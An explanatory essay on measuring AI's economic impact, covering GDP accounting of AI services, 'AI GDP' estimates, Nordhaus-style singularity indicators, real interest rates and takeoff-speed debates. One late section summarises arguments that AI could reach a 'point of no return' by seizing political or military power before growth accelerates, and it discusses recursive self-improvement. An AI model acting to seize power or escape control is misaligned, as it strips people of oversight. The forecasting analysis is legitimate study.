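A running data centre produces services, and whether a sale of those services adds directly to GDP depends on the buyer. Carpinelli and colleagues give four examples of sales that do. A person's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and OpenAI's spending on Amazon's cloud to train a model counts as investment in research and development. A defence department's use of Microsoft's cloud is government spending, and a foreign company's use of an American data centre is an export.

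When an American business buys AI to help make something else, the service is an intermediate input, and statisticians don't count it separately in GDP. Suppose a law firm pays $10,000 for AI and sells $1 million of legal advice to households. GDP includes the $1 million but doesn't add the $10,000, because the clients' fees already cover the firm's costs. If AI lets the firm do 5 per cent more work at the same prices, GDP rises by about $50,000, but the increase appears only as higher productivity in legal services.

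Carpinelli and colleagues think sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as investment does. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. Cloud companies charged between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, and running it cost about $0.2 million. At those prices a rack would pay for itself in about a year, so a year's sales would roughly match the original investment.

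This looks too optimistic. The rents are list prices from October 2025, and large customers negotiate discounts. At half the lowest price, a rack would take about 17 months to pay for itself, even if it were never idle. Carpinelli and colleagues also assume that a large share of AI services goes to final users, though they know of no data on that share. Exports of computer services, the nearest official figure for foreign sales, were only 11 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

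### Prices and quality

An estimate of real growth is only as accurate as its deflator. If spending on software rises by 5 per cent and the deflator shows prices rising by 2 per cent, the estimated quantity of software grows by about 3 per cent. If prices actually fell by 3 per cent, the quantity grew by about 8 per cent.

The revision to US growth in the third quarter of 2026 raised nominal GDP growth by 0.6 percentage points, from 5.6 to 6.2 per cent, and real growth by 0.9 points. Lower estimates of inflation therefore account for about a third of the revision to real growth. Software led the increase in measured investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

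Prices are hard to measure when products keep improving. If a new computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast, its price for a given amount of computing has halved. Statisticians account for this with hedonic adjustment, which estimates how much of a price reflects features such as speed and memory. The adjustment usually made official computer prices fall, but after decades of decline they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.

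AI services improve much faster than computers do. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) notes that official statistics treat even a 20 to 30 per cent annual fall in quality-adjusted prices as exceptional. It estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI inference falls by about 94 per cent a year.

### From electricity to spending on compute

Korinek, an economist who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey, of the Bank of Canada, set out to measure American AI production across all industries. They start with projections of the electricity that AI data centres use. They combine these with the chips' power ratings and each type's share of the chip stock to calculate how many hours each type worked, then multiply those hours by its hourly rent.

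With an overhead factor of two, for example, a site that used 1.4 million kilowatt-hours would have run its H100s for a million chip-hours. At a made-up rent of $2 per chip-hour, that computing would have a rental value of $2 million, though the owner of the chips may never have received this money.

| Year | Spending on AI compute | Growth | H100-equivalents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | – | 1.09 million | – |
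| 2024 | $90 billion | 145% | 3.41 million | 212% |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 142% | 10.7 million | 214% |

If the chips ran all year, these figures imply that an hour of H100-level computing cost about $3.90 in 2023 and $2.30 in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent of each type of chip constant, so the whole fall comes from newer chips that provide more computing per dollar. If rents on existing chips also fell, actual spending grew more slowly than the table shows.

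As a check, they estimated spending from Epoch AI's figures for world chip sales, which gave growth of 291 per cent in 2024 and 166 per cent in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference between world and American figures, but the gap for 2024 is large. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's sales figures begin in 2022, so they leave out older chips that were still working in 2023, which makes the growth that followed look faster.

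The estimates of computing capacity agree more closely. Epoch AI's world total averaged roughly 14 million H100-equivalents over 2025. About 72 per cent of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States, which would put the US total at about 10 million, close to Korinek and McKelvey's 10.7 million.

### How inference grew 39-fold

Korinek and McKelvey next estimate how much more AI output each dollar bought. They use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Earlier researchers had grouped the models into tiers by performance, and for each tier Korinek and McKelvey follow the price per million tokens of the cheapest model available. A new top tier enters the index a month after it appears, so its high starting price doesn't look like inflation.

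On average, the price of tokens at a given level of performance fell by about 97 per cent a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many. But models were also writing longer answers, with the number of tokens per answer growing about 2.2-fold a year. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as many answers:

35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16

Korinek and McKelvey assume that developers divide their computing equally between inference and training. Spending on inference therefore grew as fast as total spending, about 2.4-fold a year, and the quantity of inference grew about 39-fold:

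2.45 × 15.9 ≈ 39

Computing capacity accounts for only a small part of this roughly 39-fold growth. Spending grew 2.45-fold in 2024, and each dollar bought about 1.27 times as much computing as the year before. The remaining factor, about 12.5, is the increase in answers per unit of computing (2.45 × 1.27 × 12.5 ≈ 39). *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a shorter policy brief by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), also describes algorithmic progress as the largest force behind the growth.

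The estimate for training relies on research that found that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the tripling of physical computing, this means training output grows nearly ninefold a year. Weighted by spending, the two growth rates average 2,290 per cent for 2024 and 2,271 per cent for 2025, so total AI output grew more than 20-fold each year.

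### An island of AI

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a new measure, "AI GDP". They imagine all the data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys everything else it needs, including human labour, from the rest of the economy. AI GDP is the island's output minus those purchases.

| Item in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
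| Labour to build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The figure for AI services is based on costs rather than sales. It is 1.5 times the estimated cost of inference, to allow for the developers' margin. OpenAI's revenue run rate had only just passed $20 billion in 2025, so much of the $164 billion must be services that companies gave away or used themselves. Korinek and McKelvey see counting these services as an advantage of their method, because statistics based on revenue exclude free chatbots.

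Unlike ordinary GDP, AI GDP includes AI that businesses buy as an input, because these purchases count as the island's exports. It excludes the wages of the people who build AI services, because they live outside the island. Installing chips doesn't change AI GDP, because the island imports them and the import offsets the investment. In the ordinary accounts, the American-made part of that investment raises GDP immediately. Training counts as investment in both, though the official accounts don't separate it from other research and software.

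AI GDP was $251 billion, less than 1 per cent of American GDP and about as large as the revenue of the country's passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, however, it grew by about 2,600 per cent a year, from $42 billion in 2023 to $1.1 trillion in 2024 and $31.2 trillion in 2025, at 2023 prices.

The last figure is roughly what 2025's AI output would have cost at 2023 prices. It is about the size of the American economy, but it bears little resemblance to ordinary GDP, because nobody would have bought that much at those prices. People use AI for many minor tasks because it has become so cheap.

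### Testing the estimates

The most serious doubt is about how the index measures quality. It treats models with the same benchmark performance as equally useful, but a model can do well on a test and still be of little help at work. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, and say that their figures capture the potential for economic impact but can't show whether or when it will arrive. They also argue that growth would remain extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement in quality.

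If the useful work a dollar buys had risen fourfold each year instead of 16-fold, inference would still have grown about tenfold. With no quality adjustment, spending grew 2.4-fold and computing about threefold. AI production was therefore growing very quickly on any of these assumptions, but a growth figure above 2,000 per cent depends on the price index.

The index probably exaggerates the gain because it tracks the cheapest model in each tier. Many customers stay with a model they know or pay more for a reliable supplier, so the prices they pay fall more slowly. Others use powerful models for simple tasks that older models could have done, so the extra quality is worth little to them.

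The equal split between training and inference matters less. Korinek and McKelvey based it on anecdotal accounts because developers publish so little. Total output would have grown by about 1,690 per cent in 2024 if inference made up 30 per cent of spending, and by about 2,890 per cent if it made up 70 per cent.

Korinek and McKelvey also assume that profit margins on inference stayed about the same. If developers cut their margins to win customers, prices would fall even if the technology did not improve. A cut in the gross margin from 60 to 30 per cent would by itself reduce prices by a factor of 1.75, and inference would then have grown about 22-fold in that year, not 39-fold. They cite research that found positive but modest margins, which is consistent with stable margins, though they concede that they have little information. Developers also can't halve their margins every year, so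 margin cuts could explain only a small part of a price fall lasting several years.

A self-published review, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, recommends reading the growth rates as a signal of productive capacity rather than as growth in GDP or welfare, and suggests publishing a range for each estimate. Both suggestions fit the evidence, and the first is close to Korinek and McKelvey's own position. They calculate that the quality gains would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if those gains had passed fully into final output, but they present this only as an upper limit.

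### When AI growth would reach GDP

Computer chips show how an industry's output can grow enormously while its share of GDP barely changes. For decades the quantity of computing rose quickly, but its price fell almost as fast, so spending on chips grew much more slowly. Economists later found that official price indices had understated the improvement in chips. But researchers concluded that such errors were too small to explain the productivity slowdown of the 2000s and 2010s.

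Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion and don't claim that errors in measuring AI change today's GDP figures much. They expect AI to eventually differ from earlier technologies. Better chips and free websites still needed people to use them, which limited their effect on output, but AI that could replace workers would not have that limit.

As long as AI models compete mainly with each other, a better model lowers the price of the previous one. If AI did the same work as an employee, customers would compare its price with a wage, and the price might fall more slowly or even rise. Spending would then grow nearly as fast as the quantity of AI output, and the growth would show up in ordinary GDP.

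AI GDP in current dollars would show such a change without any adjustment for quality. It grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Three more years at that rate would take it to about $3.7 trillion in 2028, or roughly a tenth of American GDP. But Korinek and McKelvey's dollar figures come from projected electricity use and fixed rents, so they might not reflect a sudden change in prices. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to track AI with actual data by starting a satellite account, a separate set of figures that would bring together AI activity now spread across many industries.

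## Tests for an economy-wide break in growth

AI's output can multiply for years before it makes the whole economy grow noticeably faster. Economists test for that change by looking for a break, a lasting departure from past behaviour, in national figures such as productivity and the capital share. The best-known tests are by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether improvements in computing would take the economy past a point after which growth kept accelerating, and concluded that this "economic singularity" was not near.

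### Nordhaus's six indicators

In a draft of the same paper, Nordhaus (2017) argued that better computers don't necessarily make the economy grow faster, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily firms can replace those inputs with computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent.

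Suppose the price of computing falls by 10 per cent relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5 per cent more computing per worker, and their spending on computing rises by about 1 per cent relative to wages (0.9 × 1.125 = 1.01). If it is 0.8, they use about 8 per cent more, and relative spending falls by about 3 per cent (0.9 × 1.08 = 0.97). As computing gets cheaper, its share of costs therefore grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. In the second case, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy.

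In Nordhaus's growth model, all technical progress makes capital more productive:

growth of output = capital share × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of the capital stock) + (1 − capital share) × growth of labour

If labour is constant and the growth rates of the capital stock and its productivity add up to 10 per cent a year, output grows by 4 per cent a year when the capital share is 40 per cent, and by 8 per cent when it is 80 per cent. Some of the extra output is invested in more machines, so the capital stock grows faster too. Nordhaus simulated this with constant labour, a 10 per cent annual rise in capital's productivity and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200 per cent a year, even though workers' share of income was approaching zero, so such a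 transformation could happen without wages falling.

Each of Nordhaus's six indicators tests a part of this model. The results in the table come from his draft and use data up to about 2015.

| Indicator | Reason to expect a rise | Result | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Capital takes over only if it is above one | Ambiguous: close to one | Dropped |
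| Productivity growth | Better machines replace labour | Negative: about 1% a year in 2000–2014, below the 1950s peak | Kept |
| Capital share | Machines do more of the work | Positive: up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Kept |
| Ratio of capital to output | Effective capital accumulates faster than output | Negative: falling slowly since 1960 | Dropped |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Businesses switch to the capital that improves fastest | Positive, but rising slowly | Kept |
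| Productivity growth that official figures miss | Statisticians may overlook better technology | Negative: no broad acceleration outside information technology | Dropped |

For the last test, Nordhaus reasoned that if official figures missed improvements in computers, the industries that use computers would seem to produce more from the same inputs. He found no such pattern in data up to 2014.

He also considered whether consumers might speed up growth by spending more on products whose prices were falling quickly. In data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, the share spent on the products with the fastest-falling prices shrank slightly instead, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

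Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year, which his simulation reached when the capital share passed 80 per cent. He found that if the capital share kept rising at its recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80 per cent of the capital stock.

These dates are the weakest part of his argument. Growth accelerates in his own simulation, so a straight line through the early years would put the singularity too late. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If capital receives the rest of income, its share rises by 15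 points in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's trend. Growth in this scenario is also close to his threshold, although the capital share is only 55 per cent. A sudden rise in the capital share would therefore be a better warning than any particular level.

### Three indicators kept and three dropped

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) follows 12 indicators for the United States, including Nordhaus's measures of productivity, the capital share and information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because consistent, up-to-date estimates are hard to get. It dropped unmeasured productivity growth because nobody regularly estimates what the official accounts leave out, though the lab plans to add a measure from GDP-B, another of its projects.

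It dropped the capital-to-output ratio because, as mentioned earlier, the ratio could rise at first and fall later. Nordhaus's own model shows how it could fall. Once capital has taken over, output is almost proportional to effective capital:

output = constant × capital's productivity × number of machines

If capital's productivity rises by 10 per cent a year, output per machine rises at the same rate, and the number of machines per unit of output falls by about 9 per cent a year. Nordhaus expected capital per unit of output to rise because he counted capital in efficiency units, in which a machine that does twice as much work counts as two. Whether the measured ratio rises or falls therefore also depends on how well statisticians adjust for quality.

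### How the lab grades an indicator

The lab compares each indicator with simulations of what might have happened without a transformation. It follows these steps:

1. Take the logarithm of s ÷ (1 − s) for an indicator that is a share, s, so that it has no upper or lower limit. Use growth rates and interest rates as they are.
2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. Allow deviations from the trend to persist, so that a high value tends to follow another high value.
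3. Use the fitted model to simulate an alternative history, then fit the model again to that history. Repeating this many times accounts for uncertainty about the original trend.
4. From each new fit, simulate the years after 2019, with values that vary around the trend line's level in 2010.
5. Compare the latest one-year average with the simulated one-year averages.
6. Grade the result as contradictory evidence at or below the 20th percentile, mild evidence from the 80th and strong evidence from the 95th. Anything in between is neutral.

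The choice of 2010 in step 4 strongly affects the results for indicators with a long trend. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an indicator stood at 36 in 2010 and rose steadily by 0.2 a year, and that its one-year averages normally have a standard deviation of 1. The 95th percentile of the simulations would be about 37.6. The indicator would reach 38 in 2020 and count as strong evidence of transformation, even though its trend had not changed and ChatGPT's release was more than two years away. If the lab centred the simulations on the continued trend instead, the same reading would be neutral.

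The lab chose this method deliberately so that persistent trends would count as evidence, and so that an indicator that had been falling would have to recover before it could be graded mild or strong. The choice is reasonable if the slow changes of the past 25 years were the start of a transformation, because a comparison with the continued trend would hide them. But it makes the test less useful for telling whether modern AI has changed anything.

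### The readings for July 2026

The table gives all 12 grades from the July 2026 edition, with related indicators next to each other.

| Indicator | Evidence | What the lab found |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
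| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively outside its historical range |
| Capital share | Strong | Continuing its long upward trend |
| Capital share of electronics, including suppliers | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest capital share of any sector, including suppliers | Neutral | Flat and below its peak earlier this century |
| Information-processing equipment, as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels last seen in the early 2000s |
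| Software, as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising again since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D, as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Continuing its long upward trend |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence, six were neutral and none was contradictory. The count for May in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) was two strong, three mild and seven neutral. The counts differ only because of the real interest rate, which the lab's *Takeoff Tracker*, an earlier edition under another name, had graded neutral rather than mild. The lab described the rate in the same words both times, so it probably moved only slightly, but enough to change its grade.

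### Whether six positive readings are surprising

An indicator that hasn't changed has a 20 per cent chance of reading at or above the 80th percentile. With 12 independent indicators, an average of 2.4 would reach that level by chance, and six or more would only about 2 per cent of the time. Two or more would give strong evidence by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The July results look unusual judged by the number of positive readings alone.

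But the indicators aren't independent. Software is part of two of them, and electricity generation is closely connected to energy consumption. If a single event, such as a wave of investment in computers, raises several indicators, six positive readings are much more likely than calculated.

The two strong readings also come from indicators that have long been rising. Nordhaus had already found the capital share rising in data up to 2015, and noted that some analysts attributed much of the increase to housing or measurement errors. Four of the other ten indicators are at or above the 80th percentile. Ten unchanged, independent indicators would produce at least four such readings about 12 per cent of the time, so this result is not very surprising.

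All three measures of information capital gave mild or strong evidence of a break in growth, but they would also rise in an investment boom. Output and productivity growth were neutral. So far, the results fit a large investment in computing better than a change in how the economy grows.

The growth tests could miss an important but moderate effect. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. If one-year growth normally varies around 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would have to reach about 4.5 per cent to be strong evidence of a break. The tests would therefore usually miss an extra half point, but the 15 per cent growth in the extreme scenario would be easy to detect.

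### Machines that make machines

A car factory can be almost fully automated and still depend on thousands of people who make its parts. The lab therefore measures how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital along the whole supply chain. It calls this the network-adjusted private capital share. For any product:

network-adjusted share = capital's direct share of the price + the sum, over all inputs, of (the input's share of the price × the input's own network-adjusted share)

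Suppose a company sells a server for $1,000. It pays $100 in wages, keeps $100 for its owners and spends $800 on chips. The chipmaker pays $200 in wages, keeps $400 and spends $200 on machines. The machine builder pays $100 in wages and keeps $100.

| Company | Wages | Income of owners |
|---|---|---|
| Server company | $100 | $100 |
| Chipmaker | $200 | $400 |
| Machine builder | $100 | $100 |
| Whole supply chain | $400 | $600 |

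Half of the server company's value added goes to capital, but across the whole supply chain capital's share is 60 per cent. If the company replaced all its workers with machines and kept its price the same, the supply chain's capital share would rise only to 70 per cent. It would reach 100 per cent only if the chipmaker and the machine builder also paid no wages, in which case machines could make more machines without any labour.

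Electronics manufacturing matters because it makes the computers that would run such an economy. Its network-adjusted capital share was flat or slightly falling in July 2026, while the capital share of the whole economy was rising, so automation of electronics production probably doesn't explain the economy-wide increase. The lab also tracks the highest share in any sector, in case a self-sufficient loop of machines appears in another sector first.

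A high capital share isn't proof of automation. If a chip designer doubled its profit margin during a shortage, more of the price would go to capital even if the company employed as many people as before. The indicators also cover only the United States, so a chip factory in Taiwan could replace most of its workers without affecting them much.

### Real interest rates as a signal

Real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) could rise before AI has any effect on output, because people decide how much to save based on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these rates should rise if people expect either very fast growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer, or who doubt they will be alive, have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate.

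In a simple version of the standard theory:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ (gamma) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 1, impatience at 1 per cent a year and no risk of extinction, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent. If everyone were certain of 20 per cent growth, the rate would be 21 per cent.

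Savers are unlikely to be certain about future growth. Suppose they think consumption will grow either by 2 per cent a year for 30 years, or by 2 per cent a year for ten years and then by 20 per cent a year for 20 years. The table applies the same theory to a 30-year bond.

| Chance savers give to the fast-growth future | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
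| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

A 10 per cent chance of becoming rich hardly raises the rate, because savers buy the bond mainly for the futures in which they will still need the money. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years would raise it by almost the same amount, about 0.35 percentage points. A high rate therefore wouldn't show whether savers expected wealth or extinction.

In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or financial markets were badly underestimating it. On the assumptions in the table, low rates are strong evidence that investors didn't think fast growth was likely, but weak evidence against a 10 per cent chance.

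The Stanford lab uses the yield on ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The mild grade in July 2026 fits with investors having begun to take faster growth seriously. But the ten-year yield reflects little of what they expect after that period. If they expected growth to take off in 15 years, the 30-year yield should respond much more strongly.

Real rates can also rise because governments borrow more or central banks tighten policy to reduce inflation. Technology companies' borrowing for data centres may raise them too. AI would then be the cause, but the higher rates would reflect current demand for loans rather than an expectation of much faster growth.

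Comparing bonds of different lengths can rule out some of these causes. If the ten-year real rate is 2 per cent and the 30-year rate is 2.7 per cent, the implied rate for years 11 to 30 is about 3.05 per cent:

(30 × 2.7 − 10 × 2) ÷ 20 = 3.05

Central-bank policy mostly affects interest rates over the first few years. A rise in the implied rate for later years would therefore be a better sign than a rise in near-term rates that investors expect AI-driven growth, though worries about government debt decades ahead could also cause it.

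Economists also disagree about the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly provided more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them in the future. But if it led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, even rich people might want much more money than they have, which would give them a good reason to save now.

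Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which the households that are richest when transformative AI arrives gain control of most of the automated labour. Households compete for that advantage, which raises interest rates substantially before the technology exists. If Maresca is right, a given rise in rates could reflect a smaller expected increase in growth than the simple theory implies.

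Nordhaus's draft makes the opposite prediction, that returns on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which the return on capital before depreciation is:

return = capital share × output ÷ capital stock

Both the capital share and output per machine rise as the singularity approaches, so the return should rise too, as the Stanford lab expects.

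### Adoption and productivity by industry

AI can raise productivity across the economy only if businesses use it. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. It publishes new results every two weeks, so the survey is much timelier than the national accounts. Soto and colleagues found that AI use was rising and was generally more common in larger firms.

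The survey counts a company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Other surveys suggest that most firms still use AI only lightly. Surveys of workers have also mostly shown rising use, but the Stanford lab notes that some recent ones found a decline in use at work. Widespread adoption is probably necessary for a transformation, but a cheap and mildly helpful office tool would also be widely adopted.

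Soto and colleagues also compare labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in three groups of industries. Information, finance, and professional and business services are highly exposed to AI, while construction, utilities, transport and hospitality have low exposure. The middle group includes manufacturing, retail, education and health. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries, but its growth trend has been fairly steady in all three groups.

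The difference between industries is therefore not evidence of an AI effect by itself, because it existed before modern AI. A better measure is the change in the difference:

change in gap = (high-exposure growth − low-exposure growth) now − the same difference before

If productivity had been growing by 2.5 per cent a year in industries highly exposed to AI and 0.5 per cent in the least exposed, the gap would be 2 percentage points. If those rates rose to 4 and 0.7 per cent, the gap would widen to 3.3 points. That would be early evidence of an AI effect, unless something else had helped the highly exposed industries at the same time.

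Experiments find that AI helps people work faster, but they usually measure a single task. If a programmer spends a fifth of the week writing code and AI makes that part 10 per cent faster, the week's output rises by only about 1.8 per cent. It may not rise at all if the extra code has to wait for someone to review it.

Official statistics may also miss some of the gains. Statisticians often infer the output of service industries from their revenue. If AI let an accounting firm do the same work at half the price, its revenue would fall by half, and its measured output could fall too unless the price index captured the lower price. Many of the industries most exposed to AI sell services of this kind, so measured output is least reliable in the industries where an effect should appear first.

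## Which signals come first, and how long they take

Productivity and GDP could take years to reflect a change already under way inside AI companies. Forecasters disagree about whether economic growth would speed up early enough to give any warning.

### The dispute over GDP

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known test for the speed of "takeoff", the transition from AI of little importance to AI that dominates the world. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, records that he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring much faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

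Christiano argues that economic output would grow very quickly before extremely capable AI arrives, because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build. Developers should therefore be able to make a very capable AI first. Since they are trying to make AI useful, this weaker system should be almost as useful as the stronger one, and businesses would adopt it before the stronger one arrived.

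Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, objects that a small improvement in intelligence can make an enormous practical difference, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built almost nothing. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, whereas developers do select AI systems for usefulness. Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep early AI out of much of the economy, so that growth stays on its old trend until AI is powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

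*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that even steady progress in AI could look sudden in GDP, because AI's contribution could multiply for years while still small. A reply published with the essay, evidently by Christiano, works through a simple case in which AI does the same work as people and total output is human output plus AI output. The table assumes that human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

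| Year | AI output at the start | Growth in total output during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 3 | 11 | 20% |
| 4 | 33 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and would double if human output also grew slightly. A yearly tripling of AI output is therefore close to the boundary of Christiano's test. If AI output grew fourfold a year, total output would rise by only about 50 per cent in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, total output would nearly triple in that time, so the takeoff would count as slow.

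The reply raises its author's probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to 40–50 per cent, mostly for cases near this boundary. It suggests watching how large AI revenue becomes before AI is transformative. Revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, but revenue in the tens or hundreds of billions would not settle whether takeoff will be fast or slow. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate, about $135 billion on figures reported in 2026, is still in that lower range.

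Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argues that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. His argument runs as follows:

1. People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe need to act before the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk.
2. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, each after a delay.
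3. The advances required may be different. A political faction might gladly pay $1 million a day for one brilliant AI adviser, but AI can replace most workers only if it costs less than they do.
4. The delays may be different too. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Seizing political or military power can be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.
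5. The point of no return could therefore come years before growth accelerates, though it could also come later.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly its old trend. Growth didn't clearly pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and he doesn't claim that the point of no return must come first.

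Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, partly because companies could develop and sell AI products much faster than they could earlier technologies. But *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. AI could then be a very powerful research tool while GDP barely changed.

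Kokotajlo is right that GDP is a poor warning sign for someone worried about losing control of AI, because nobody has good grounds for assuming that GDP growth would speed up before the danger arrived. GDP is still the outcome to measure for someone asking whether AI is changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### Three paths to faster growth

Under gradual automation, businesses across the economy hand over more and more tasks to AI. The signals should appear in the order described earlier, from chips to incomes, with the capital share and GDP growth rising last. Chip output keeps growing but doesn't have to accelerate.

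In a software loop, AI improves the algorithms used to make AI, and the better AI improves them further. This can happen on existing chips. Suppose computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold. If AI raised efficiency growth to ninefold, effective compute would grow 22.5-fold, but chip statistics would not show the difference. The early signs would be inside AI companies, such as how much of their research computing goes to AI agents. Outsiders would next see models improving faster than their training compute could explain.

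In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI research to be automated before the wider economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the possibility that AI, by improving its own software, gets much better at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but not at most other jobs. AI research would then accelerate, but economic growth wouldn't.

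In a chip loop, AI speeds up the design and manufacture of chips. Better designs would come first because existing factories can make them. Computing capacity per wafer would therefore rise before the number of wafers did. Yield, the share of dies that work, would rise next. A factory that raised its yield from 60 to 80 per cent would produce a third more working dies from the same wafers. Faster construction of tools and factories would take longest to have an effect.

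Chip output can also accelerate because buyers spend more, as it did in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more computing, and they say this is already happening at individual companies. Telling a chip loop from a spending boom requires comparing output with investment. If chipmakers doubled their investment and computing output doubled, the extra spending would be enough to explain the growth. If output quadrupled, and neither falling equipment prices nor earlier investment explained the difference, AI might be making the industry more productive.

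| Path | Early signs | Later signs | Last signs | AI chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual automation | Chip orders, capital spending | AI revenue, adoption, productivity in exposed industries | Capital share, GDP growth | Grows, but need not accelerate |
| Software loop | AI's share of research work, algorithmic efficiency | Models improve faster than training compute explains | AI revenue, adoption and GDP growth, if the gains spread | Need not change |
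| Chip loop | Computing capacity per wafer, yields | Chip output per dollar invested, power demand | More factories, capital share of electronics, GDP growth | Accelerates |

The paths can overlap. A software loop would make each chip more valuable, so developers would probably order more of them. But a stable growth rate in chip sales is evidence only against a chip loop, and can't rule out a software loop, which might move fastest.

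### How strong the software loop is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more researchers or training compute. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests in a single score. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI

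The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort increases by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1, which happens when each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1).

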